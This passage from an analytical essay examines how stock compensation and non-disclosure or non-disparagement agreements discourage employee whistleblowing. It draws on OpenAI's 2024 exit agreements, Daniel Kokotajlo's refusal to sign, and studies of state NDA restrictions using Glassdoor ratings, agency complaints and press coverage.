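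These results can both be right, because options and shares create different incentives. The holder of an option gains when the share price rises but loses nothing more once it drops below the fixed purchase price. A shareholder keeps losing as the price falls, so she should worry more about a fraud that might destroy the company. However, the lower recorded fraud in the Chinese result could also mean that ownership plans made employees keep quiet, since researchers usually learn of a fraud only once somebody has exposed it.

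Some employees seem to protect themselves without telling anyone. *When Employers Speak Up* cites a 2021 study by Gao and Jia in which employees cut their holdings of company stock while the company was misstating its accounts. In the formula above, this raised h, the chance of selling first, which gave those employees more reason to stay quiet.

### Experiments with managers

An experiment can vary the type of pay while keeping the company and the wrongdoing the same. Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, compared restricted stock, which the holder may not yet sell, with unrestricted stock. When large rewards for whistleblowing were available, restricted stock could make managers more likely to report than unrestricted stock did. Without such rewards, restricted stock could discourage reporting.

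The finding about large rewards makes sense, since managers who can sell their shares freely can do so before anyone else finds out, instead of reporting. The effect without rewards goes against the argument that people who cannot sell will report early to protect their investment. A manager who cannot sell may instead think mainly about the immediate loss a report would cause her.

A reward can offset that loss if the case is large enough. Posner notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays eligible whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. The employee with $2 million in shares would lose $600,000 if the price fell 30%. A 10% award would cover that loss if the SEC collected at least $6 million.

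Scheetz and colleagues tested options in a larger study, described in a working paper they were still revising. They recruited 211 people who had received stock options from an employer, most of them managers or executives. Each read about a department manager who discovers that a superior is recording expenses as assets, which overstates profits. Options made up about 80% of the manager's yearly pay. The researchers varied whether the first 25% of the options could be exercised the next day or only in four years, and whether the purchase price was $20 or $40 when the shares traded at $30. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report the superior through an anonymous hotline.

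| | Option price $20 | Option price $40 |
|---|---|---|
| First options exercisable tomorrow | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| First options exercisable in four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

People with $20 options that they could exercise the next day were the most willing to report, although they should have been the least willing if valuable options discouraged reporting. But the differences are small and uncertain. The largest, 0.59 points, is about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers varied. Timing and price together explained only 1.7% of the variation in answers. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.034 for the combined effect, but they halved it by testing in one direction only. The usual test gives about 0.07, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

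Scheetz and colleagues also surveyed a control group of 216 salaried employees without such options. They averaged 5.85, compared with 5.69 for the option holders, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers took this as support for Sloan, but the support is weak because 57% of the control group said they had held stock options at some time. The data are also consistent with a true reduction of about 0.45 points.

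Of the participants whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their stock on discovering the accounting problem, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as half. When asked whether they realized that selling would be insider trading, 85% said yes. People who intended to sell were neither more nor less likely than others to say they would report the problem.

These results all concern an imaginary employer, and every group's average was above 5 out of 7. Few real employees who suspect fraud report it that readily, and people tend to give answers that make them look good. Bartuli, Mir Djawadi and Fahr (2016) avoided part of this problem by running a laboratory experiment on whistleblowing in which participants' choices had real financial consequences. A version in which participants own shares in a small laboratory company and lose money if they report the company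 would test the theory much better than another questionnaire.

### From accounting fraud to safety concerns

Accounting fraud deceives shareholders, so the share price usually falls when the truth comes out. Many safety problems mainly threaten people outside the company. Van Loo (2026) points out that US whistleblower protections are strongest when employees help shareholders, for example by reporting securities fraud. Employees who object to profitable harm to the environment or consumers risk being seen inside the company as hurting shareholders.

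The same difference weakens a shareholder's reason to report early. Suppose skipping a safety test creates a 1% chance of an accident that would halve the company's value. A long-term shareholder who stays silent then loses 0.5% of her holding on average. If reporting the skipped test would lower the share price by 2.8%, her shares give her a reason to stay quiet, however many outsiders the accident would hurt. The Chinese finding that ownership reduces fraud is therefore little reassurance about safety.

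However, a safety warning may not lower the share price at all. Anthropic still listed at a very high valuation two months after Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation post. But Coxon was warning about a danger that the company's leaders had already discussed in public. Evidence that the company had hidden a failed test might have worried investors far more, so his case is a poor guide to how such a disclosure would affect the price.

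Private companies have no daily share price, so a disclosure hurts employees through the next funding round or tender offer. An employee who expects to sell in two months has a reason to delay reporting until then. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (Scheetz, 2021) found that when their restricted stock vested further in the future, people in public companies tended to report more, while people in private companies tended to report less. Earlier research cited in the paper found that employees of private companies are less likely to report overall. This is some reason for concern about private AI companies, though the typical private company does not pay its staff in shares worth millions.

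The main reason to expect a stronger effect in AI is that employees' holdings are much larger. In the imaginary $2 billion company, the average employee's options covered about $24,600 of stock. The average Anthropic employee's shares were worth roughly 1,800 times as much. The fact that a small sum doesn't influence an accountant at an ordinary company is weak evidence of how people behave when a disclosure could cost them millions, and no study has yet tested stakes of that size.

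## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they would lose their vested equity unless they signed a release of claims, which included a promise, with no end date, not to disparage the company. Nobody is known to have lost vested equity under these terms, but employees deciding whether to sign could not know whether OpenAI would enforce them, and most signed.

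### The company that held the equity

OpenAI's employees held units in Aestas Management Company, LLC, which held an interest in a second company, Aestas, LLC. The terms that mattered most to someone leaving are in the operating agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), dated April 10, which applied to each employee as if she held the interest directly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it for the OpenAI company that managed Aestas, and also for the members, because that company had power of attorney for them.

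Grants vested over the usual four years, with a one-year cliff. A notice on the first page warned that the company might never make a profit. Holders could not freely transfer their units, so those who wanted cash depended mainly on sales that OpenAI arranged or approved.

An employee who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If she missed the deadline, all her units, including the vested ones, were "cancelled and reduced to zero" under the agreement as of the day she left, so she also had to return any distributions she had received since then. The same deadline applied to the estate of an employee who died.

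This clause required a release of claims about events up to the employee's departure, "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". It did not mention criticism, but that wording let OpenAI write the release, and OpenAI added promises about what the employee would say in future. She could have objected that a promise not to criticize does not belong in a release of claims. The clause gave her some support, since it barred OpenAI from using the release to reduce her rights over anything that happened after she left. But she would have been risking her equity on a disputed reading of page 51 of a long legal document.

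### A 60-day deadline and a seven-day offer

OpenAI (2024) gave employees who resigned a set of papers that began with a termination letter. The letter confirmed the resignation, ended vesting on the last day of work and declared the employee a "Withdrawn Member", which started the 60-day period for signing a release. It stated that to keep vested units, "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days". It did not mention that the release would restrict what the employee could say.

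The letter gave a departing employee 60 days to sign the release, but the release became void if she did not sign it within seven days. After that she would need a new copy from OpenAI, while the 60 days kept running. An employee who spent two weeks looking for a lawyer would still have had more than six weeks left, but she would have had no valid release to sign.

Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who exposed the agreements, reviewed two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, quotes her conclusion that this left little time to find an outside lawyer. She wrote that most former employees "folded under the pressure".

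The release offered departing employees no severance pay, only the right to keep the equity units they had already earned. They also had to declare that they were signing without duress and were not relying on any statement outside the document. If a manager had assured an employee that OpenAI would never enforce the non-disparagement clause, this declaration would have made it harder for her to hold the company to that assurance.

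### What a signature ruled out

The non-disparagement clause covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party, if the employee made them in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It protected the company and its officers, employees and equity holders.

The non-disparagement clause had no exception for true statements. Defamation law already covers damaging falsehoods, so the word "disparaging" would add little unless it also applied to opinions and true facts. A former employee could have argued that careful technical criticism is not calculated to harm anyone's reputation. That reading is plausible, but she would have had to persuade an arbitrator.

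The same paragraph forbade interference with OpenAI's relationships with its suppliers, investors and current or prospective employees. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, interpreted this as banning almost anything that might damage the company. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it was meant only to stop people from stealing business relationships, and the post acknowledged that he might be right. If well-informed readers disagreed about the text after studying it without a deadline, an employee with a week to decide could hardly be sure what she was giving up.

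Another clause required her to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and closest family, but she was liable if any of them told someone else. The clause did not expressly forbid her to admit that the agreement existed, but she could not tell anyone else about the non-disparagement promise, because it was one of the terms. Piper read the restriction more strictly and reported that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. On either reading, she could not tell a colleague who was about to resign what to expect.

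The release also restated the confidentiality duty employees had accepted when they joined. It defined protected information broadly enough to include "staffing", "practices" and "philosophies", and only the chief operating officer could consent to disclosure.

Employees who signed could still report concerns to government agencies, and the release expressly preserved rights that they could not legally sign away. But they gave up any money they might recover through an agency's case, and a July 2024 complaint to the US securities regulator objected to terms of this kind. They also risked breaching the agreement if they discussed a concern with an outside expert or a reporter, even if they used only public information.

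### Refusing compared with signing and speaking later

If OpenAI established that a former employee had broken the agreement, it could recover her equity, claim damages and make her pay its legal fees. Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco. The two sides shared the arbitration costs, and the loser paid the winner's legal fees unless the law forbade it.

| Choice on leaving | Vested units, under the documents | Freedom to criticize |
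|---|---|---|
| Sign and stay silent | Kept, but OpenAI decides when holders can sell | Given up |
| Sign and later criticize | OpenAI can recover them if it establishes a breach | Used at the risk of damages and legal fees |
| Refuse to sign | Cancelled after 60 days | Limited by the confidentiality agreement from hiring |

Someone who refused to sign the exit agreement lost her units by default, without OpenAI having to prove anything. But OpenAI had to win a case before it could take equity from someone who had signed and then spoken out.

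Suppose an employee had $2 million in vested units and believed the letter. Refusing to sign would cost her all of it. If she signed, later criticized OpenAI and faced a 10% chance of losing a case, she would lose $200,000 of equity on average, plus the risk of damages and fees. Signing now and deciding later whether to speak therefore looked much cheaper. But signing also meant making a promise, and some people keep their promises even if they think nobody would sue them for breaking them.

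### Exclusion from share sales

A former employee could also refuse to sign, reasoning that OpenAI would not carry out its threat to cancel pay he had already earned. Piper described one who declined to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped warning that it could cancel his equity and instead told him that it could prevent him from selling it.

The Aestas agreement supported this threat. OpenAI's managing company decided the timing and price of each tender offer, how many units holders could sell, and "the unitholders and purchasers who may participate". It could exclude someone without showing that they had done anything wrong. Exclusion would also have attracted less attention than cancellation, because the holder would still own the units on paper.

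In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Beth Barnes, a former employee who went on to lead research at METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described the restrictions on what holders could do with their units. OpenAI allowed sales only intermittently, and it did not let her donate her equity or give it to another employee. The stakes had grown by the October 2025 sale, when missing a single sale could delay a fortune by a year or more.

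OpenAI could also buy out the interest of anyone who had left, at any time and for its fair market value, whether or not they wanted to sell. In a fast-growing company, a forced sale can mean missing large gains. If OpenAI had bought out a $2 million stake and its value had then risen fivefold, the former holder would have missed $8 million of gains.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, resigned in May 2024. Two years later he still held equity in the company, which he estimated in court was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). His stake shows how much a person could gain by keeping equity after leaving, but because he was a co-founder, it is a poor guide to the sums involved for most staff.

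### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. He wrote on his LessWrong page that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. He refused to sign the exit agreement.

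Time estimated that Kokotajlo stood to lose about $2 million in equity. He found it hard to value but thought it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. These estimates imply that his family would have had about $350,000 left, or less, so his finances were much like those of the hypothetical former employee with $2 million in shares and $200,000 in other assets. But she faced only a 10% risk of losing her shares, whereas Kokotajlo accepted what looked like a near-certain loss and wrote about the equity as something he had already given up.

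He explained at the time that he wanted to retain his ability to criticize the company in the future, and in effect he paid to keep that option. He had no specific revelation he wanted to publish, and he said he was not yet sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention.

An agreement signed on departure, like OpenAI's, can suppress criticism that the employee has not yet thought of. When she leaves, she may have only a vague unease about the company, and few people would give up $2 million for the right to express it. Two years later she may see the company do something that her inside experience helps her understand, but she has already promised not to criticize it.

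Although he refused the exit agreement, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. But he was able to say in August 2024, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. A former employee who had signed the exit agreement would have had to consider whether that remark was derogatory and whether it revealed protected information about "staffing". Even if a lawyer thought both arguments were weak, the employee might have decided that the remark was not worth the risk.

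### From the first report to the reversal

Piper published her first report in Vox on May 17, 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had worked on the same safety team, had resigned that week, and people were speculating about why. Piper argued that people were speculating because former employees were not talking, and that the exit agreement explained their silence.

The threat to vested equity evidently did not silence everyone, even among people with a lot to lose. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), Leike publicly shared his concerns about OpenAI's commitment to studying long-term risks. He did so within days of resigning, when the 60-day period would still have been running.

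Altman apologized on X on May 18. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, even if people refused to sign. He said of the provision for cancelling equity, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (quoted in Pixel Envy).

Piper's second report, on May 22, included company documents with executives' signatures. Altman, the chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and the chief operating officer Brad Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting the same day. In February, a deal that let employees sell their stakes had valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so many of the people at the meeting probably held valuable units under the same rules as former employees.

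On May 23 OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from their non-disparagement promises and removing the language from its exit papers. Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused. OpenAI completed the reversal six days after Piper's first report, although the provision had been in place for years.

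### What the signatures prove

Gizmodo took the leaked documents as a sign that Altman had known about the threat to vested equity. His signature on the Aestas agreement weakens his denial, because that agreement contains the 60-day rule and the cancellation of units. Signing it also makes him responsible for the rule, but does not prove that he had read the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare. The agreement also lacks the non-disparagement promise, which appears only in the release.

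The evidence about Kwon is stronger. He was general counsel when he signed the termination letter, which is short, and the threat is in one plain sentence. Diane Yoon, who ran OpenAI's human resources, signed it too. Lightcap's name is on the signature page of the release, and he was the officer whose consent former employees needed before disclosing protected information.

Kwon told employees in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team "did catch this ~month ago", according to an extract from Vox's report posted on Hasnain's blog. It is hard to see how a company's top lawyer could sign such a letter without understanding it. He may have signed a standard form without thinking about it, but that would mean nobody senior had reviewed a threat to employees' main asset in about five years. His account also implies that OpenAI had known about the problem for some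 weeks before Piper's first report without telling its former staff.

Altman's honesty came up again in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit. Musk's lawyer cited testimony from seven former OpenAI officials that Altman was not trustworthy, DW reported. That testimony attacked his character in general and does not establish what he knew about the exit papers. The jury sided with OpenAI after less than two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The defense had argued that Musk sued too late, so the verdict does not settle the matter either.

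### Limits of the release

OpenAI's statement, which Quartz quoted, made an exception where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. OpenAI did not say how many people remained bound under this exception. They may well have included senior staff, who know most about how the company makes decisions, because people usually need some bargaining power to obtain a mutual promise.

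OpenAI told some former employees by email that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". It told others that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, which left the rest of the agreement in force, including the ban on disclosing its terms.

One person who left when OpenAI was still a nonprofit wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that he had wanted to announce that OpenAI had released him from his agreement, but realized he was still forbidden to reveal that the agreement had existed. He asked the company for permission, and received it, before saying anything in public. He had never held equity, so his caution was not a response to a financial threat.

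Barnes also noticed that the release could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. OpenAI had sent her an informal email, so she was unsure of the email's legal status. OpenAI would probably have struggled to sue someone after telling her in writing that she was free to speak. Still, a nervous person could reasonably have asked for a signed document.

The reversal dealt with vested equity and non-disparagement. It did not remove the manager's power to choose who could join a tender offer, although the October 2025 sale was open to former staff. It also did not protect current employees from losing their jobs. That risk came up again in October 2026, when three dismissed workers accused OpenAI of punishing them for speaking about safety or working with outside researchers. The company denied the accusation, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment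 to safety* (2026).

### How much criticism the agreements suppressed

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed. The LessWrong post listed former staff from public information and estimated that more than 500 may have signed. That figure counts people who left, whether or not they signed. It includes some from before 2019, who had no equity at stake, and could include others who refused or never received the agreement.

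By the time of the estimate, only five people had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them, though the other 495 were not necessarily still bound. Piper was confident that OpenAI had released people widely, and she noted that most recipients of the email said nothing publicly. Some may have thought, like the early employee, that they were not allowed to comment. Others probably saw no reason to discuss an old contract.

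The post's main concern was people who had gone on to work in AI policy or to test AI models for safety, including some in government. If one of them had secretly promised never to criticize OpenAI, others would have relied on her judgment without knowing about the conflict of interest. Another commenter replied that people in those jobs already avoid criticizing individual companies so as not to seem partisan. That is a fair point about routine work, but an evaluator matters most when she finds something seriously wrong.

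It is also uncertain how far money kept anyone silent. Barnes, who had signed the release, wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it, and she had sold all of it the year before. She thought signing probably did influence her, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

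She did feel unable to share criticism freely, and believed that many other researchers felt the same. She put this down mainly to other causes:

- Confidentiality agreements covered anything she had seen inside a company.
- AI companies could retaliate informally, for example by cooperating less on research or making life harder for a critic's colleagues.
- Researchers often preferred to be seen as neutral experts instead of campaigners.

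Her account is only one person's, and someone who has sold her shares has less to fear than someone whose savings depend on them. But events after May 23 give it some support. OpenAI had released most former employees from their non-disparagement obligations but left their confidentiality obligations in place. If non-disparagement had been the main obstacle, many former employees would be expected to voice new criticism based on public information. If confidentiality mattered more, criticism should have continued to lack detail.

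In June a group of current and former employees published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying allegations thin. Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing", but his only specific complaint in the press coverage was about Microsoft. He said some employees thought it had put an updated GPT-4 into its Bing search engine before testing the model properly. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggested that the employees' agreements might explain the lack of detail. Kokotajlo never signed the exit agreement, so it cannot explain why he gave so little detail. Either he held back because of the confidentiality agreement he signed when he was hired, or he had little more to disclose.

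This is a weak test, because people had only a few weeks to consult lawyers and decide whether to trust an email, and most former employees still owned units that would lose value if they damaged the company. Still, the lack of detail suggests that cancelling a non-disparagement clause, by itself, leads people to disclose less than the clause's critics may have hoped.

The exit agreements probably did the most harm by restricting opinion and comment, which confidentiality rules don't cover. A former employee can often judge a company's public safety claims better than an outsider can, without revealing anything secret. For years OpenAI asked departing employees to give up the right to share such judgments in exchange for their own earnings, and it did not allow them to explain their silence. The public record is not enough to estimate how many of them had something to say.

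## What employees said after states restricted non-disclosure agreements

Three US states provide much better evidence than OpenAI of what silence clauses do in general. OpenAI released a few hundred people from their promises during a scandal, and nobody had measured what they were holding back. Between January 2019 and January 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois barred employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment, while leaving trade secrets protected. The laws took effect on dates unrelated to events at any one company, so researchers could compare what employees there said before and after the laws with what employees said in other states.

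As in everyday usage, "NDA" in these studies generally covers non-disparagement clauses too.

### How many workers have an NDA

*Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research finding that in 2017 about 57% of US workers were definitely or probably under an NDA, and 88% of companies used them for at least some staff. HR Dive reported that a newer survey by Pennsylvania State University and the advocacy group Lift Our Voices put the share of workers at about 45%. NDAs may not have become rarer, because many people are unsure what they signed and the result depends on how a survey counts them. NDAs are more common in technical work. Arnow-Richman and colleagues put the share at 73% for computer and mathematical jobs.

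Many of these agreements cover far more than trade secrets. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) cites a set of employment contracts revealed in trade secrets lawsuits. Of these, 97% covered anything the employer deemed confidential, and 40% made no exception for information that was already public. Employers that sue over secrets may write stricter contracts than most, so the typical NDA is probably somewhat narrower.

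### Ratings on Glassdoor

*Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) is the main study. It uses reviews from Glassdoor, where people anonymously rate current and former employers from one to five stars. The 2022 working paper version analyzed about 3.7 million reviews written between January 2015 and June 2021. Anonymity gives reviewers some protection, but more than 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to find out who wrote a review, although most failed.

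Glassdoor does not record who has signed an NDA. The researchers therefore used answers from 33,000 workers to a question on Payscale, a site that estimates what people could earn, to calculate the share of workers with an NDA in each of 15 industries. The share ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. Industries with more NDAs had higher average ratings, which could mean that NDAs hide bad experiences or that the industries that use them more are better places to work.

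To find out which, the researchers used difference-in-differences, the same method as the Chinese study of share ownership plans. This method measures the laws' effect only if, without them, ratings in the three states would have moved in parallel with ratings elsewhere.

The same three states passed other workplace reforms at about the same time, including limits on forced arbitration, and raised their minimum wages. These changes could have improved jobs and raised ratings, so comparing states was not enough. The researchers also compared industries with many NDAs to industries with fewer. If NDAs had been suppressing criticism, ratings in the three states should have fallen most in the industries where NDAs were most common, and by more than any similar shift in other states.

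They did. The table gives the estimated effect for an industry with average NDA use. The figures come from a summary by the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works.

| Measure | 2022 working paper | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average employer rating | down about 5% | down about 6% |
| Length of the "Cons" section | up 8% | up about 8% |
| Mentions of harassment | up 22% | up 24% |
| Advice to management | up 3% | up 6% |

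The "Pros" section did not change in length, so people were not simply writing more. In the working paper, one-star reviews became 16% more common and five-star reviews 14.5% less common. Among people who posted more than one review, ratings fell by 11%, which suggests that some had held back in their earlier reviews.

Reviewers also became less likely to hide their job titles. Titles are optional on Glassdoor, and 16% of reviewers who gave one to three stars left theirs out. The laws reduced that share by 3.6 percentage points, or 23%, and the drop was larger in reviews that mentioned harassment. Just before California's law took effect, Glassdoor changed its review form in a way that made titles harder for some users to hide, but that change affected all states and industries in much the same way. The drop is the study's best sign that fear had been keeping people quiet, because employees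 who had only become angrier would have had no obvious reason to reveal more about themselves.

### How large the effect was

The size of the fall in ratings is less certain than its direction. Sockin and colleagues estimated how much further ratings fell for each extra percentage point of NDA use, then multiplied by 60, roughly the average percentage. But NDA use was at least 41% in every industry, so the resulting figure depends on extrapolating to a hypothetical industry with no NDAs. The same estimate implies a gap of only about 0.08 stars, or 2% of the average rating, between construction and professional services, the two industries at the extremes of NDA use.

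The simpler comparison shows an even smaller drop. In industries with above-average NDA use, ratings in the three states fell by 1.2% relative to the same industries elsewhere. The more elaborate comparison gives a larger drop partly because ratings rose in industries with few NDAs. The researchers attribute that rise to the other reforms, which would have lifted ratings in every industry in those states and hidden some of the effect of the NDA laws. That is reasonable, but higher minimum wages would mostly please people in restaurants and shops, where NDAs are relatively rare. In that case the more elaborate comparison would exaggerate the effect. Adding local earnings to the analysis changed the result little, so wages are unlikely to explain most of it.

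With only three states, the drop in ratings could also be due to chance. The researchers reassigned the three laws to random states 500 times, and in 5% of those reassignments, ratings appeared to fall by more than they did under the real laws. This is respectable evidence, though weaker than millions of reviews might suggest. A cautious estimate is that the laws lowered ratings by between 1% and 6%.

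### Complaints to federal agencies

Sockin and colleagues also looked at formal complaints, which take more effort than a bad review and are easier to trace. Sexual harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26% in the three states relative to others (33% for men and 16% for women). The increase for women was not statistically significant, partly because their charges had already risen the year before. The data do not include industry, so the researchers could not check whether charges rose most in industries where NDAs were most common.

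They also counted complaint-driven inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The estimated rise was 43%, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. It also came a year late, when the pandemic had given workers many new reasons to complain. The published paper's abstract does not mention either agency.

In *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, Cheng, Li and Yang studied the same question by comparing individual workplaces in states that had restricted NDAs with workplaces elsewhere. They found a significant increase in OSHA inspections started by whistleblowers in the states with restrictions, which supports the less certain result in the Glassdoor paper.

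Even before the new laws, an NDA could not lawfully stop anyone from complaining to either agency, so any increase in complaints that the laws caused is evidence that NDAs had deterred people from making complaints they were legally free to make.

Some workers may post a review instead of reporting a problem to regulators, so more public criticism does not always mean more reports. deHaan and colleagues cite research by Koenraadt, Raghunandan and Ruchti in which Glassdoor reviews about safety were followed by fewer inspections prompted by whistleblowers, and employers did not improve their safety measures.

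### Corporate news

To test whether employees also talked more to reporters, Holstead and colleagues counted business press articles about 2,293 listed companies from 2018 to 2021. They compared companies headquartered in the three states with companies in the same industry elsewhere. The average company appeared in 3.9 articles a quarter. After the laws, coverage of companies in the three states rose by 0.243 articles a quarter relative to the others, which is about 6%, or roughly one more article a year.

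The increase was in news about legal issues, crime and corporate social responsibility. Coverage of earnings and other financial matters did not change, and neither did the number of press releases. The negative share of non-financial news also rose by about one percentage point. Investors reacted more strongly to negative articles than before, which suggests that those articles contained new information. The stronger reaction also means that an employee who owns shares might lose more by talking to a reporter.

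The researchers then searched the full text of the articles for signs that a reporter had spoken to employees or to anonymous sources, such as "people familiar with the matter". The number of these articles rose by 0.015 per company per quarter, or one extra article every 17 years for the average company, which is only 6% of the total increase. The true share must be higher, because reporters often use what employees tell them without citing them, but there is little direct evidence that employees were behind the extra coverage.

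Classifying companies by headquarters also makes the comparison less accurate. One of the paper's examples of employees helping reporters is a 2020 Wall Street Journal article about Amazon. Amazon has its headquarters in Washington state, so it belongs to the group that the laws supposedly didn't affect, even though many of its employees work in California. Misclassifications like this usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

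Antitrust cases are another possible cause of the increase. California is home to some of the largest internet companies, and the major cases governments brought against them in 2020 would have produced a lot of negative legal news even without changes to NDA law. The comparison within industries partly addresses this problem, and the researchers found an increase in each of the three states separately, so California's technology companies are unlikely to explain the whole result.

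Companies with more employees than the median gained 0.558 non-financial articles a quarter, while smaller ones had no significant increase. Holstead and colleagues suggest that people at a large company feel safer because it is harder to work out who talked. That is plausible, but large companies also get more coverage to begin with, so the same percentage increase produces more articles. Sockin and colleagues found no clear difference between large and small employers in the Glassdoor reviews, which never show the author's name.

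### Costs to job seekers and better employers

An NDA affects job applicants and competing employers as well as the people who sign it. Suppose two companies both have a four-star rating, one because it treats employees well and the other because its unhappy employees are afraid to post reviews. Applicants cannot tell them apart, so the better company gets no advantage from treating people well. Applicants with friends inside a company can ask them privately, so the harm falls mostly on those without connections.

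If this describes real labor markets, company ratings should vary more once employees can speak freely. In the working paper, Sockin and colleagues found that the standard deviation of company ratings within a local industry rose by 3%, although the data were noisy even before the laws. According to the Upjohn Institute summary, ratings fell mostly at companies that already had low ones. The 2022 version instead reported more negative reviews of companies with above-average ratings, so it is less clear which employers had been hiding the most.

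deHaan and colleagues argue that a company that gives up its NDAs on its own exposes itself to every complaint but gains little credit, because applicants rarely know which companies use them. The same reasoning helps explain why an AI company might keep a clause even if it would be happy for every company to drop it.

They tested whether better information also led to better workplaces. Their study covers 13 states that restricted NDAs between 2018 and 2020, and it compares locations of the same company in states with and without a new law. That removes anything that affects the whole company, such as a new chief executive. After the laws:

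- recorded injuries fell by about 6%
- total hours worked fell by about 4%
- safety violations and employment violations each fell by about 1%
- companies filled vacancies about 2% faster, which is less than a day on an average of 38.5 days.

Because injuries and hours both fell, injuries per hour worked fell by only about 2.5%. Some of these laws also seem unlikely to have made anyone safer. Tennessee's and Vermont's dealt only with sexual harassment, so they didn't help workers who wanted to talk about dangerous machines. Many of the 13 states, including New York and California, also had long pandemic restrictions, which would have reduced hours. The vacancy result is more reliable than the injury result because it holds without the 2020 data and in a comparison of neighboring counties across state borders. deHaan and colleagues call their paper an early draft.

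Still, their findings help interpret the Glassdoor study, which had no data on when any wrongdoing happened. The rise in complaints could have reflected more wrongdoing. But if workplaces were improving at the time, the rise more likely came from people becoming more willing to talk about bad experiences they had already had.

Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026) found in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* that startups subject to laws weakening NDAs hired fewer women, apparently because they saw a greater legal risk. These startups also promoted more women, and more of their male managers left. An AI company that can no longer rely on NDAs to keep employees quiet could similarly avoid hiring applicants who seem likely to raise safety concerns.

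### Retaliation rules, #MeToo and publicity

Besides restricting NDAs, all three laws barred retaliation against employees who spoke out, which could have increased speech by itself. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that this kind of protection made workplaces safer without any change to NDAs.

The comparison between industries partly separates the two causes. Retaliation rules protect workers whether or not they have signed an NDA, so they should encourage criticism in construction as well as in finance. Ratings fell more where NDAs were common, which is evidence that the contracts mattered, though not conclusive evidence, because employers may also retaliate most in industries that use many NDAs.

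The differences between states only partly fit the idea that contracts were keeping employees quiet. Ratings fell clearly in California, where the law was the broadest and applied to agreements people had already signed. New Jersey's law was the narrowest, and its effect was not statistically significant. But ratings also fell clearly in Illinois, where the law covered only new agreements. The working paper's data end 18 months after that law took effect, when many Illinois reviewers must still have been under older agreements. Either they did not know the law excluded those agreements, or something other than the contract had changed their minds.

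Publicity may partly explain the laws' effects. Sojourner told the Star Tribune in 2021 that he had expected little change, because few employees would have heard of the new rules. *Breaking The Silence*, a study of New Jersey's law by Lift Our Voices, quotes a business owner who had never heard of it. But news stories about NDAs became more common in the three states in the year before the laws. When Sockin and colleagues accounted for this coverage, the effect on ratings shrank by 20% and the effect on hiding job titles by 27%.

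News can prompt people to report even when no contract or law changes. OSHA used to issue press releases about violations only if the penalty was above a certain amount, so some workplaces were near a publicized case more or less by chance. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) found that after a press release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry, and by more when the release mentioned OSHA's whistleblower program.

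The #MeToo movement, which led to the laws, is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. It made people more willing to talk about harassment everywhere, and perhaps more so in California, where the film industry is based. Sockin and colleagues found that ratings in industries with many NDAs fell in the three states within three months of the first reports about the film producer Harvey Weinstein in October 2017, then recovered before the laws took effect. Ratings would not have recovered if the movement had caused a lasting shift in attitudes.

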